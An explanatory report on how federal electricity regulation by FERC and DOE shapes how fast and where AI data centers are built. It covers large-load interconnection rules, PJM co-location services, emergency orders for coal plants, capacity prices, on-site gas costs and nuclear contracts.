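# How FERC and DOE electricity decisions affect the pace and location of AI data center construction

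## How a US data center gets electricity, and what FERC and DOE control

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. The US Department of Energy (DOE) can propose rules to FERC and, in an emergency, order power plants to run. For most of the agencies' history, the local utility and the state decided how a factory or an office building got its electricity, with little involvement from either agency. Both are now involved with AI data centers because a single campus can now need as much power as a large city, and because the Trump administration wants companies to build these data centers quickly.

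Watts measure the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to a utility rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. A campus that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 8.76 TWh in a year. The biggest campus now planned, in southern Ohio, is to reach 10 GW, and OpenAI has leased it for 20 years, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*.

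### From request to power

A developer with a site starts by asking the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. Where requests cost little, developers file many of them, sometimes in several places for the same project. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2026) reported that Oncor, a Texas utility, had more than 180 GW of large loads (very large single users) in its queue in May 2026. Georgia Power had more than 15 GW in April, but that figure covers only customers who had committed to taking service.

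Engineers at the utility or grid operator then study the request by adding the new load to a computer model of the network and looking for lines and transformers that it would overload. They typically assume that the customer draws its maximum under the worst conditions and ignore any ability to cut back, according to the Nicholas Institute, a policy center at Duke University. A study usually takes months, and can take more than a year when requests pile up or when a project drops out and the engineers have to redo the work for the projects behind it in the queue.

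If the study finds overloads, the grid needs upgrades. A new substation commonly takes one to three years, utilities often order large transformers two years or more ahead, and a long new line can take most of a decade. Meanwhile, the utility and the customer negotiate a contract, usually over some months, that settles who pays for the upgrades and how much power the customer must pay for even if it never uses it. The final step is energization, when the utility switches the site on, often in stages. Even then, the customer may not get all the power it requested by the date it requested, and ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), a guide from the grid operator for most of Texas, includes reasons why this can happen.

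These durations are rough because the published statistics are much better for power plants than for their customers. One end-to-end figure comes from northern Virginia, which has the largest data center cluster in the world. Dominion Energy, the utility there, disclosed in 2024 that the wait for new large loads in Loudoun County had grown from about three years to between four and seven, according to Bloomberg reporting that *Power and grid* summarizes. Dominion attributed the longer wait to the high-voltage lines into the area rather than a shortage of power plants.

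The data center itself is quicker to build, typically taking one to three years, because it is a private building on one plot and much of its equipment is factory-made. A transmission line crosses the land of many owners and may need approval from more than one state. A new power plant has to wait in a queue to connect to the grid. *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, a report from the energy data company Enverus, puts the average time in the queue at 4.9 years for projects that reached construction or operation in 2025. Gas plants averaged 3.4 years and wind farms 8. Texas was the fastest region at 2.9 years to construction, while California and New York took more than 7. In PJM, the largest US grid operator, the wait from application to operation had passed eight years by 2025, according to an analysis by the research group RMI cited by the Compute Law Blog.

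A data center does not always have to wait for a new power plant. It can use existing plants and lines if they have spare capacity. On most grids they do for most hours of the year, but they can run short when demand peaks.

### Grid operators, firm service and capacity

In much of the country, a grid operator runs the transmission system and wholesale market for many utilities. FERC regulates six of these operators, listed in McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders Directing All Six RTOs/ISOs* (2026): PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC; MISO in the Midwest; SPP on the Great Plains; and the operators for California, New York and New England. Texas has a separate grid, which FERC mostly does not regulate. In most of the Southeast and parts of the West, utilities run their own lines without a grid operator.

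Customers have traditionally bought firm service, which the grid operator or utility plans for and makes available at all times. A customer with non-firm service accepts that the operator can cut it off when the grid is short of capacity. The grid needs enough wires and power plants to serve a 500 MW firm load even in the worst hour of the year. It doesn't have to serve an interruptible load in that hour, so engineers may find that the load requires few upgrades or none, which matters a great deal to a data center in a hurry. In return, the data center must sometimes slow its computers or start its own generators. This option is still new. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create three transmission services for data centers that sit beside power plants and are willing to limit what they draw, and Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) projected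 that the full arrangement would start only in 2027.

Capacity markets are meant to secure enough power plants for the hour of highest demand. PJM forecasts peak demand for a coming year, adds a safety margin, and holds an auction. Plant owners offer to be available that year, and some customers offer to cut their use. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, and pays every successful bidder the price at which the auction settles. The auction covers only these commitments, and electricity is traded separately. Utilities and other retail suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to households and businesses.

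PJM's capacity price for the year starting June 2026 was $329.17 per megawatt per day, according to comments filed with FERC by the Joint Consumer Advocates of Pennsylvania and Delaware. A temporary collar limited how far the price could move. At that price, capacity for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $120 million a year, before the safety margin. A forecast that includes many new data centers raises the price for everybody, including people who live far from one. High prices are supposed to bring in new power plants, but a plant that needs years to connect to the grid can't supply the capacity being auctioned for next year, which is one reason PJM has recently bought less capacity than it needs.

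### Who decides what

The basic law, the Federal Power Act of 1935, gives FERC authority over transmission in interstate commerce and over wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. States keep authority over retail sales to final users, local distribution lines and power plants. Judge Pillard wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), a federal appeals court decision, that states have decided for almost a century which plants utilities must build, expand or close. State and local governments also decide where a data center or a new power line may go.

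A large load such as a data center is a final user, so states regulate the sale of power to it as a retail sale. But it often connects directly to the high-voltage network, which FERC regulates. In 2003, FERC's Order No. 2003 set standard procedures and a standard contract for connecting power plants above 20 MW, but FERC never did the same for customers. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Large Load Interconnection Proposal Risks Regulatory Collision Course* (2025) describes the result as a "patchwork" of special tariffs, one-off contracts and interconnection agreements.

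The Supreme Court has not settled the question, but it addressed a related one in *New York v. FERC* (2002). It held that FERC's power over interstate transmission does not depend on whether the electricity goes to a reseller or directly to a consumer, which supports the case for federal authority. But the Court also let FERC decline to regulate transmission that utilities bundle into an ordinary retail sale, and did not decide whether FERC could regulate it. Many data centers buy this bundled service, particularly in states where one utility owns both the power plants and the wires.

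### DOE's proposal of October 2025

DOE cannot write these rules itself. But under section 403 of the DOE Organization Act, the energy secretary may propose a rule on anything within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable deadline for final action. FERC must consider the proposal and take final action on it, but can decide what that action is. Secretaries have seldom used this power.

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to start a rulemaking on large electricity loads. His letter and the accompanying draft, published as the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), gave FERC until April 30, 2026, to act. The draft was formally an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which FERC describes as a "pre-proposal" for gathering comments before the agency suggests a specific rule.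 It defined large loads as those above 20 MW, copying the threshold for power plants, and invited comment on whether there should be a threshold at all. A 20 MW site is one five-hundredth the size of the planned Ohio campus, so the threshold would also cover many ordinary data centers and factories.

Wright set out 14 principles. Several would treat big customers much as FERC already treats power plants:

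- They would pay standard study deposits, show that their projects were ready, and face penalties for withdrawing, which should thin out speculative requests.
- They would pay for 100% of the network upgrades that the studies assigned to them. DOE asked whether they should get some of this back later as credits.
- Utilities and grid operators would study loads and power plants together where practicable, since a plant next to a data center can spare both of them some upgrades.

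Other principles cover what DOE calls hybrid facilities, where a data center and a power plant share one grid connection. DOE's example pairs a 500 MW load with a 600 MW plant. If the owners give up any right to draw power from the grid, engineers need to study only the 100 MW left over for export. The site must then have equipment that prevents it from drawing grid power, so if the plant breaks down, the data center loses power unless it has a backup. The utility serving a hybrid facility would pay for transmission based on the site's right to withdraw power. It would pay for ancillary services, the small adjustments that keep a grid stable from second to second, based on the site's full peak demand, without subtracting the plant's output.

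The seventh principle would affect speed the most. Customers who agree to let the grid operator curtail them would get a faster study, and DOE asked whether 60 days would be enough, which is very short by current standards. But if the study finds that a site needs a new line, the developer still has to wait for that line. The larger gain would come from taking the customer's agreement into account in the study, which the Nicholas Institute argues can "dramatically reduce" the upgrades the study identifies. DOE went some way towards this by requiring that the operator's control over the load be reliable enough to use in planning.

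Before diverting part of an existing plant from the public grid to a new customer on the same site, the plant's owner would also need a study looking at least three years ahead. The owner would have to pay for any upgrades and wait until they were in service.

The proposal depends on FERC having authority over the connection of loads, which Wright acknowledged it had not historically claimed. DOE gave four arguments that FERC has this authority. First, connecting to the transmission system is a critical part of open access to it, as FERC had already found for power plants. Second, large connections directly affect wholesale rates, which FERC must keep just and reasonable. Third, the proposal leaves retail sales and the siting of power plants to the states. Fourth, any other reading would defeat the purposes of the Federal Power Act. To avoid intruding on state authority, the draft covered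 only connections made directly to transmission facilities.

The third ground is the most open to attack. A utility often negotiates the connection and the sale with the same customer at the same time, overseen by the same state commission, so the two are harder to separate in practice than on paper. R Street Institute's *Large loads may get new grid hookup rules* described the proposal as directing FERC to take over processes that state regulators now oversee. Mark Christie, a former FERC chair, questioned both the reach into state authority and who would bear the costs, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *U.S. Secretary of Energy Requests Acceleration of Large Load Interconnection* (2025). Even if the federal government won on every point, the states would keep authority over the retail contract, the site and the power plants. In June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to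 the six grid operators instead of adopting the draft as a national rule.

### Emergency orders

DOE can act alone under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order power plants to run during a war or an emergency, such as a sudden jump in demand or a shortage of generation. Some orders last only days and come at the request of a grid operator facing extreme weather. In May 2026, for example, DOE allowed PJM to call on backup generators at data centers for three days, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

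The other kind stops old plants from closing. Before 2025 DOE had never kept a generating unit running past its retirement date, Utility Dive reported. It now does so with 90-day orders that it renews repeatedly. Power Magazine's *DOE has issued more than 40 Section 202(c) emergency orders* (2026) counted six plants in April 2026, totaling about 4.4 GW: Campbell in Michigan, Eddystone in Pennsylvania, Schahfer and Culley in Indiana, Craig in Colorado and Centralia in Washington. All but Eddystone burn coal. In June DOE added a coal unit of about 465 MW at the Stanton plant in Florida. Orders for the first six plants were still in force at the start of December.

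The plants have not run much. According to Utility Dive, five of the original six produced 1.5 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about 0.7 GW and 65% less than a year earlier. Centralia had not run under its order by late April, and Craig ran for about two weeks. Campbell, the largest, ran at 46% of its potential output, compared with almost 66% in the same months of earlier years.

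A plant with low output can still be useful as a reserve for the few hours when power is short. DOE says Campbell has run regularly when demand was high and wind and solar output was low (Electric Energy Online, 2026). But a reserve plant has to work when it is needed, and both Schahfer units were out for repairs in the spring. CenterPoint, which owns the Culley unit, estimated that keeping it running would take up to $20.5 million and 14 weeks offline.

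The orders mostly keep existing capacity from closing. They add no new plants, though they can leave a region with more capacity than it had planned for. Michigan is the clearest case, because the Campbell plant's owner had already arranged replacements that would more than offset its closure. It is doubtful that the orders help anyone connect a data center, because a utility signing a long-term contract cannot safely rely on a plant kept open by orders that each last 90 days.

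The legal basis for DOE's section 202(c) orders is also weak. On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled against DOE's first order for the Campbell plant, holding that section 202(c) covers only a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by DOE rather than the states. DOE issued a seventh order for the plant two months later. By then the owner had spent more than $300 million keeping it open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026).

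### Federal land

DOE also owns land where data centers could be built. In 2025 it listed 16 of its sites as possible locations, several of them left over from the nuclear weapons program, with land, water and transmission lines already in place. OpenAI's Ohio campus is on one of these sites, the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, where OpenAI and its partners plan six years of construction (Shillcock, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, 2026). At Savannah River in South Carolina, DOE has chosen the contractor Amentum for lease talks on a data center with 2 GW of its own generation (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). DOE also asked for bids at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but rejected them for now to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

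DOE has described the Kentucky project, at Paducah, in more detail than the others. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) outlines a 1.8 GW campus with 2 GW of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. DOE says the surplus will go to the regional grid, but batteries only store power, so the new plants would have about 0.2 GW to spare when the campus is at full load. Unlike the emergency orders, the project would add new supply, but DOE does not expect construction to finish until 2031, and the Kentucky Public Service Commission still has to approve the power contract.

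## The case that federal grid rules set the pace

A developer can build a data center in one to three years, but a new large load in Loudoun County may wait up to seven years for power. While it waits, the developer pays for land and a building, and any chips it has bought lose value as better ones come out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in.

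Proponents argue that much of the wait comes from rules. Under PJM's older rules, a large data center seeking full firm service would probably have had to wait for every upgrade it needed, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a note from the law firm Foley. If PJM can connect the site earlier, on condition that it cuts its power use when the grid is strained, the data center can start on the existing wires while the utility builds new ones. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, attributes the mismatch between building times and grid delays to tariffs rather than engineering.

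FERC approves the tariffs, so on this view it can speed up or slow down construction. FERC chairman Laura Swett said in December 2025 that clearer rules would "help release the bottleneck of large load investments" in PJM, according to Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation's Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*. When it announced its June 2026 orders, FERC promised "speed to power", a phrase developers also use.

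A project can also lose its place in line for procedural reasons. In August 2026, PJM removed a 750 MW project by the nuclear company Oklo from a study cycle because of deficiencies in its application, including a report and checklist that PJM said Oklo had failed to resubmit. FERC rejected Oklo's complaint in September, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

### How much room the grid has

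Connecting customers early only works if the grid has power to spare most of the time. The best-known estimate of this spare capacity is *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University's Nicholas Institute. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the bodies that keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment. Together, these cover about 95% of US peak demand. For each one, they treated the highest summer and winter peaks as the most the existing system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and assumed that the new customers would cut back whenever total demand exceeded that ceiling, so larger additions required more cutbacks.

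| Energy the new customers give up in a year | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cutback | Average length of a cutback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In nearly nine out of ten of the hours when the new customers had to cut back, they could keep at least half of their load running. PJM had the most room of any region, with space for 18 GW of new load at a 0.5% cutback.

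These figures are rough and probably optimistic. Norris and colleagues did not model the transmission network, so a region with spare power plants might still lack the lines to reach a particular site, the problem Dominion blamed for the delays in Loudoun County. They also assumed that all the capacity that could serve the highest peak would be available all year, although plant owners schedule maintenance for spring and autumn. The cutbacks would also cluster in heat waves and cold snaps, when a data center might have to run its backup generators for several days in a row.

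Still, the study gives the argument about rules a physical basis, because most of the spare capacity it found is unavailable to customers that insist on firm service. In the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, electrical engineer Savalia (2026) expects flexible customers to get power first.

### Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

FERC's first big decision on co-location, which means placing a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly, stopped an expansion. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's connection agreement allowed it to send 300 MW straight to the campus, and PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW. The utilities American Electric Power and Exelon objected that the campus would benefit from the grid without paying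 for it. They estimated this could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers.

On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the amended agreement by two votes to one. To depart from its standard connection agreement, PJM must show that the change is necessary because of a specific reliability concern, a novel legal issue or some other unique factor. Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See held that PJM had not shown this. Christie added that co-location could have huge consequences for reliability and consumer costs. Willie Phillips, then the chairman, dissented. He thought that the arrangement justified a departure because it was the first of its kind, and that the rejection created needless obstacles for an industry important to national security.

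FERC clarified its reasoning in April 2025 but did not change the outcome, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Data Centers*. Two months later, Talen and Amazon announced a much larger deal, for up to 1,920 MW through 2042. Under the new deal, the local utility would deliver the plant's power over the public grid and charge for transmission. The companies planned to switch to this arrangement in spring 2026 and reach the full amount by 2032.

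The case supports the view that FERC can hold up a project, since the extra 180 MW could not go ahead in the form the companies wanted. But a developer with a willing supplier can get around a refusal, as Amazon did when it signed a contract within eight months for four times as much power as FERC had turned down. The ruling seems to have affected who pays for the grid more than how much Amazon could build.

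### New services for data centers beside power plants

The decision left other developers unsure what FERC would accept. Three weeks later, Constellation, which owns the largest US nuclear fleet, filed a complaint that PJM's tariff was unjust, according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*. In February 2025 FERC issued a show cause order, telling PJM and the utilities that own its transmission lines to defend their co-location rules or propose better ones. The order gave developers nothing they could use yet. The utilities had each been treating co-location differently, as Policy Gradients' *Standby or Stand Firm* describes.

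On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's tariff was unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear terms for co-location. It ordered PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service alongside the existing firm option, network integration transmission service. A site that takes none of the four has to isolate itself completely from PJM's grid, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025) explains.

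Suppose a 500 MW data center sits beside a new 400 MW gas plant, so it needs 100 MW from the grid when the plant runs at full output.

| Service | What the site reserves | What it pays for | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | 500 MW firm, because PJM counts the data center's whole demand | Transmission and capacity for 500 MW | A long wait for upgrades |
| Interim network service | 500 MW non-firm, until the upgrades are ready | Transmission at the full network rate, but no capacity | Cuts ahead of a grid emergency |
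| Firm contract demand | 100 MW firm | Transmission and capacity for 100 MW | Losing up to 400 MW when the plant fails |
| Non-firm contract demand | 100 MW, when the grid has room | Transmission for the amount reserved, but no capacity | Losing the 100 MW when the grid is short, and everything if the plant fails at the same time |

At PJM's capacity price for the year starting June 2026, the capacity bill would be about $60 million a year for 500 MW and about $12 million for 100 MW, before the safety margin. The smaller reservation may save less than this difference, because with network service the plant's owner could earn back much of it by selling the plant's capacity in PJM's auction. With firm contract demand, that capacity is already committed to the data center. The smaller reservation still reduces the transmission bill and may spare the site some upgrades. Mondaq's *FERC Orders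 PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* gives a similar example, in which a 1,000 MW load with 900 MW of its own generation buys 100 MW of firm service.

Both contract demand services require a separate meter for the data center and equipment that limits how much power the site can draw from the grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. Without the limiting equipment, the failure of a 400 MW on-site plant would instantly put 400 MW of unplanned demand on the grid. Customers taking firm contract demand must commit for at least a year, and an "anti-toggling" rule stops them from switching between firm and non-firm service to take advantage of capacity prices (Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026)).

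The interim service matters most for speed because it lets a data center that eventually wants firm power start running before the upgrades are finished. According to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*, the customer pays the full network rate from the start but no capacity charge, and cannot combine the service with either kind of contract demand. A company with billions of dollars of chips to install may accept occasional power cuts to start years earlier.

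Other parts of the December order made co-location harder. The owner of an existing plant must complete and pay for any upgrades needed for reliability before diverting the plant's capacity from the grid to a co-located customer. That makes new plants more attractive for co-location than existing ones. FERC also struck down rules from 2004 that let customers subtract their on-site generation from the demand used to calculate their transmission bills. Large data centers could have used those rules to avoid most transmission charges while still relying on the grid for backup. Smaller customers can still subtract their on-site generation, and existing contracts get a transition period.

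PJM needed several attempts to turn the order into a tariff. In April 2026 FERC sent back parts of PJM's definition of co-located load, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). On June 18 FERC set rates and terms for the three new services but told PJM to rewrite some of its study procedures and its rules on behind-the-meter generation, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

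### Six orders in place of a national rule

The same day, FERC responded to DOE's proposal for a national rule on connecting large loads by issuing six show cause orders, one for each grid operator it regulates. FERC preliminarily found that each operator's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable because it did not deal adequately with large loads. FERC gave the operators 60 days to defend their tariffs or explain how they would change them, and later extended the deadline to November.

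FERC wanted changes in five areas: faster studies, protection for other customers from the costs, terms for co-location, services for flexible loads, and studies of power plants that serve a nearby load. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. DOE had proposed a threshold of 20 MW.

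The orders avoided the weakest part of DOE's proposal. According to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, FERC relied on its established authority over transmission service and did not claim broad authority over connecting retail customers. It also told the operators to protect existing deals. This approach took longer because the orders did not change any tariff themselves, so a developer applying the next day faced the same rules as before. The orders also did not apply in Texas or most of the Southeast, where much of the construction is happening.

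FERC kept DOE's docket open in case the regional approach falls short. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that if the operators failed to fix the problems, FERC would dictate the solutions. He called this "a statement of duty" rather than a threat (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

The regions differed widely in how prepared they were to handle large loads. MISO, where data center capacity has grown by 43% a year since 2020, acknowledged that its tariff gave no consistent or transparent way to evaluate them, according to the law firm Day Pitney. SPP was the furthest ahead because FERC had approved its High Impact Large Load process in January 2026. That process aims for a decision within 90 days on connecting a customer. FERC had also approved a faster study for power plants that serve such a customer from no more than two substations away.

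In June FERC added a conditional service for SPP. A data center can take non-firm power for up to seven years while the utility builds the infrastructure needed for firm service (Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*, 2026). That is long enough to complete most transmission projects. It is also longer than many AI chips stay competitive, so some developers might reasonably decide they never need firm service.

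### Whether data centers should wait for power plants

PJM's independent market monitor, which checks the region's markets for abuse and poor design, thinks speed is the wrong goal. It argues that connecting a data center before the region has enough power plants leaves everybody with a less reliable grid and higher capacity prices. While PJM and its members were debating how to serve the growing demand, the monitor proposed a queue for large loads, so that none could start up until the capacity and transmission to serve it were in place. On November 25, 2025, it filed a complaint asking FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it can serve them reliably, and to make PJM write this into its tariff, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. While the complaint was pending, PJM's board chose other measures instead of the queue.

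FERC denied the complaint in March 2026. It found that the monitor had not met its burden of showing that PJM's tariff was unjust or that PJM was breaking its own rules, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026). The ruling did not establish that PJM has enough capacity for the coming data centers, and PJM's recent failure to buy as much capacity as it needs gives the monitor's concern some support.

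PJM then filed a compromise plan on August 13, 2026. New large loads could connect without waiting for new power plants, but those that did not bring enough generation of their own would have to cut back before other customers in a shortage. Starting with the auction for 2029/2030, PJM would also exclude these loads when calculating how much capacity to buy, so that they would not raise prices for everyone else. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presented the plan as a way to connect data centers while protecting households from outages.

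On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, though it accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry to track such loads. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC held that the curtailment service and the related rules on bringing new capacity either appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction or had not been shown to be fair. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reported that FERC saw an intrusion on state authority and possible discrimination.

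The decision meant that developers without a power plant would no longer face being first in line for power cuts. It also removed a way to connect large loads without PJM having to find capacity for all of them. FERC had already approved curtailment for customers who choose non-firm transmission service. PJM's plan would have imposed curtailment on customers because they lacked generation, which is mostly under state authority.

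### The November 2026 filings

All six grid operators proposed new tariffs in response to the June orders, five by November 16 and SPP a few days later. PJM, whose proposal is the most ambitious, would study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. It would also open the three new transmission services to any qualifying large load, whether or not it is beside a power plant. Most data centers are not beside one, so this change could affect the pace of construction more than the December order did.

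Gayed, who drew partly on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reported that customers on the new services would have to cut their use within five minutes of PJM's instruction. Missing one instruction would bring a 120-day suspension, and missing a second would end the service. A data center could hardly accept these terms without batteries or generators on site, and a developer would have to weigh a possible four-month shutdown against the years it might save.

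Other operators put more weight on discouraging speculative requests and limiting costs. According to Gayed, MISO proposed a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and would make customers pay for upgrades even if they never built the data center. SPP would cap the upgrade costs shared across the region at $500,000 per megawatt, up to a maximum of $25 million, which a project would reach at 50 MW.

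Four operators also named a wholesale price at which they would cut off non-firm customers: $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. If these triggers work as Gayed describes, non-firm service would differ greatly among the four regions. Power often costs more than $25, so a non-firm customer in SPP could face frequent cuts, while one in New England might lose power only when the grid was under real strain.

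Not all big customers welcome PJM's proposal. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, Miller (2026) argued that PJM's "mega queue" would slow down both new power plants and customer connections. This could happen because a combined study would expose data centers to delays when power plants drop out, as well as when other data centers do. PJM expects the opposite, because one study could show where a new plant and a new load cancel out each other's need for upgrades. Nobody will know which effect is larger until PJM has run a full cycle.

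### What is in force

As of early December 2026, a developer can rely on SPP's FERC-approved 90-day process and conditional service. In PJM, FERC has settled the main terms of the new services for co-located data centers, but the full arrangement is unlikely to start before 2027. In June, FERC also approved PJM's expedited interconnection track for a limited number of new power plants, which runs through the end of 2027. Commissioner David Rosner wrote that this order alone would not deliver the infrastructure the region needs, and that state officials would also have to act (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026)).

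The November filings are still proposals. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so the first decisions should come in January 2027, though it can ask for more information and restart the 60-day period. Until then, developers outside SPP mostly depend on older tariffs and individually negotiated contracts.

There is no documented case of a data center getting power sooner because of these rulings. The first example will most likely come from SPP, but its fast process is less than a year old, and a quick study does not help much if the utility then needs three years to build a substation. Showing a gain would require comparing the date a utility first offered a customer with the date the power came on, and utilities rarely publish either date.

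## The case that developers can build around the grid

A company with enough money can often get around a refusal, as Amazon did at Susquehanna. Electricity is a small share of an AI data center's cost, so a developer can pay well above the grid price for another source and still gain overall if the chips start running sooner.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing used for AI, has argued most clearly that developers can build around the grid. In its July guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) expects US power supply to keep up with data centers, because companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too. The guide's main example is Elon Musk's xAI, which brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines.

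### What power costs a 1 GW campus

Epoch AI estimates that a typical campus with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their useful lives. It assumes that grid power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the equipment runs at 71% of its maximum on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. On those assumptions, the campus uses 7.1 TWh a year and its power bill is about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total.

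On-site gas costs more, mainly because the developer has to buy the power plant. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives installed prices of $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt for turbines and engines. It describes one Texas campus that will have 1.64 GW of generation for every gigawatt of computing. At that ratio, the plant for a 1 GW campus would cost about $3 billion, or $0.4 billion a year when annualized at the rate Epoch AI uses for buildings. Fuel would add about $0.26 billion a year, assuming gas at $4 per million British thermal units (Btu) and a plant that burns 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Maintenance might add another $0.1 billion.

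| Item, for a 1 GW campus | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and everything else except electricity | $7.9 billion a year |
| Grid power | $0.6 billion a year |
| On-site gas power, if the plant lasts as long as the buildings | About $0.75 billion a year |
| On-site gas power, if the developer writes off the plant as fast as the chips | About $1.1 billion a year |
| Starting a year late | More than $5 billion |

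The last figure scales up an estimate in Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which puts the cost of a one-year delay at more than $500 million for a 100 MW data center. The loss depends on what the developer has already bought. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that everything except the computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt, so buildings without chips would cost the developer roughly $1.8 billion a year. If the chips were already installed, the developer would bear most of the $7.9 billion while earning nothing. Pandey and colleagues put the missing revenue at $10–12 billion, though the developer can earn some of that after the campus opens.

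On these numbers, on-site gas raises the campus's total cost by 2–6%. If a year's delay costs $5 billion, a developer could pay about nine times the grid price for power that year and still break even. The extra cost is a larger share of profit, which is only $1.5–3.5 billion on revenue of $10–12 billion, but it is still much smaller than the cost of waiting.

This shows what developers are willing to pay for power, but not how fast anyone can deliver it. A cheap part can delay an expensive project if it is out of stock. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint on US computing. Both positions can be right for a few years, until factories and builders catch up with demand.

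### Nuclear power

Technology companies have signed three kinds of nuclear contract, and only some bring new power to the grid. Of the deals below, Vergueiro's *The Gigawatt Gap*, a personal newsletter, lists the Microsoft restart and the three for new reactors. The other three are among the companies' largest deals involving existing plants.

| Buyer | Plant | Size | Promised date | New supply before 2030? |
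|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (running) | 1,920 MW | Full amount by 2032 | No |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois (running) | 1,121 MW | 2027 | No |
| Microsoft | Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania (restart) | 835 MW | 2028 | Yes |
| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa (restart) | 615 MW | 2029 | Yes |
| Google | Kairos Power reactors (new) | 500 MW | 2030 or later | No |
| Amazon | X-energy reactors (new) | 5,000 MW | 2039 | Little, if any |
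| Meta | Up to eight TerraPower Natrium reactors (new) | About 2,800 MW | First in 2032 at the earliest | No |

A contract with a running plant is the quickest to arrange, but the plant's power already serves other customers, who then need a replacement. The main exception is a plant that would otherwise close. For example, Meta's contract may help keep the Clinton plant open after its state subsidy ends in 2027.

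The two restarts would add 1.45 GW if both meet their dates, enough to power one large data center campus. As of December 2026, none of the restarts or new reactors had reached its promised date. The companies are ordering reactor designs that nobody yet operates commercially in the United States. Vergueiro cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that nuclear plants cost $6,417 to $12,681 per kilowatt to build, compared with $1,290 for gas plants. So nuclear power will do very little to help developers build around the grid before 2030.

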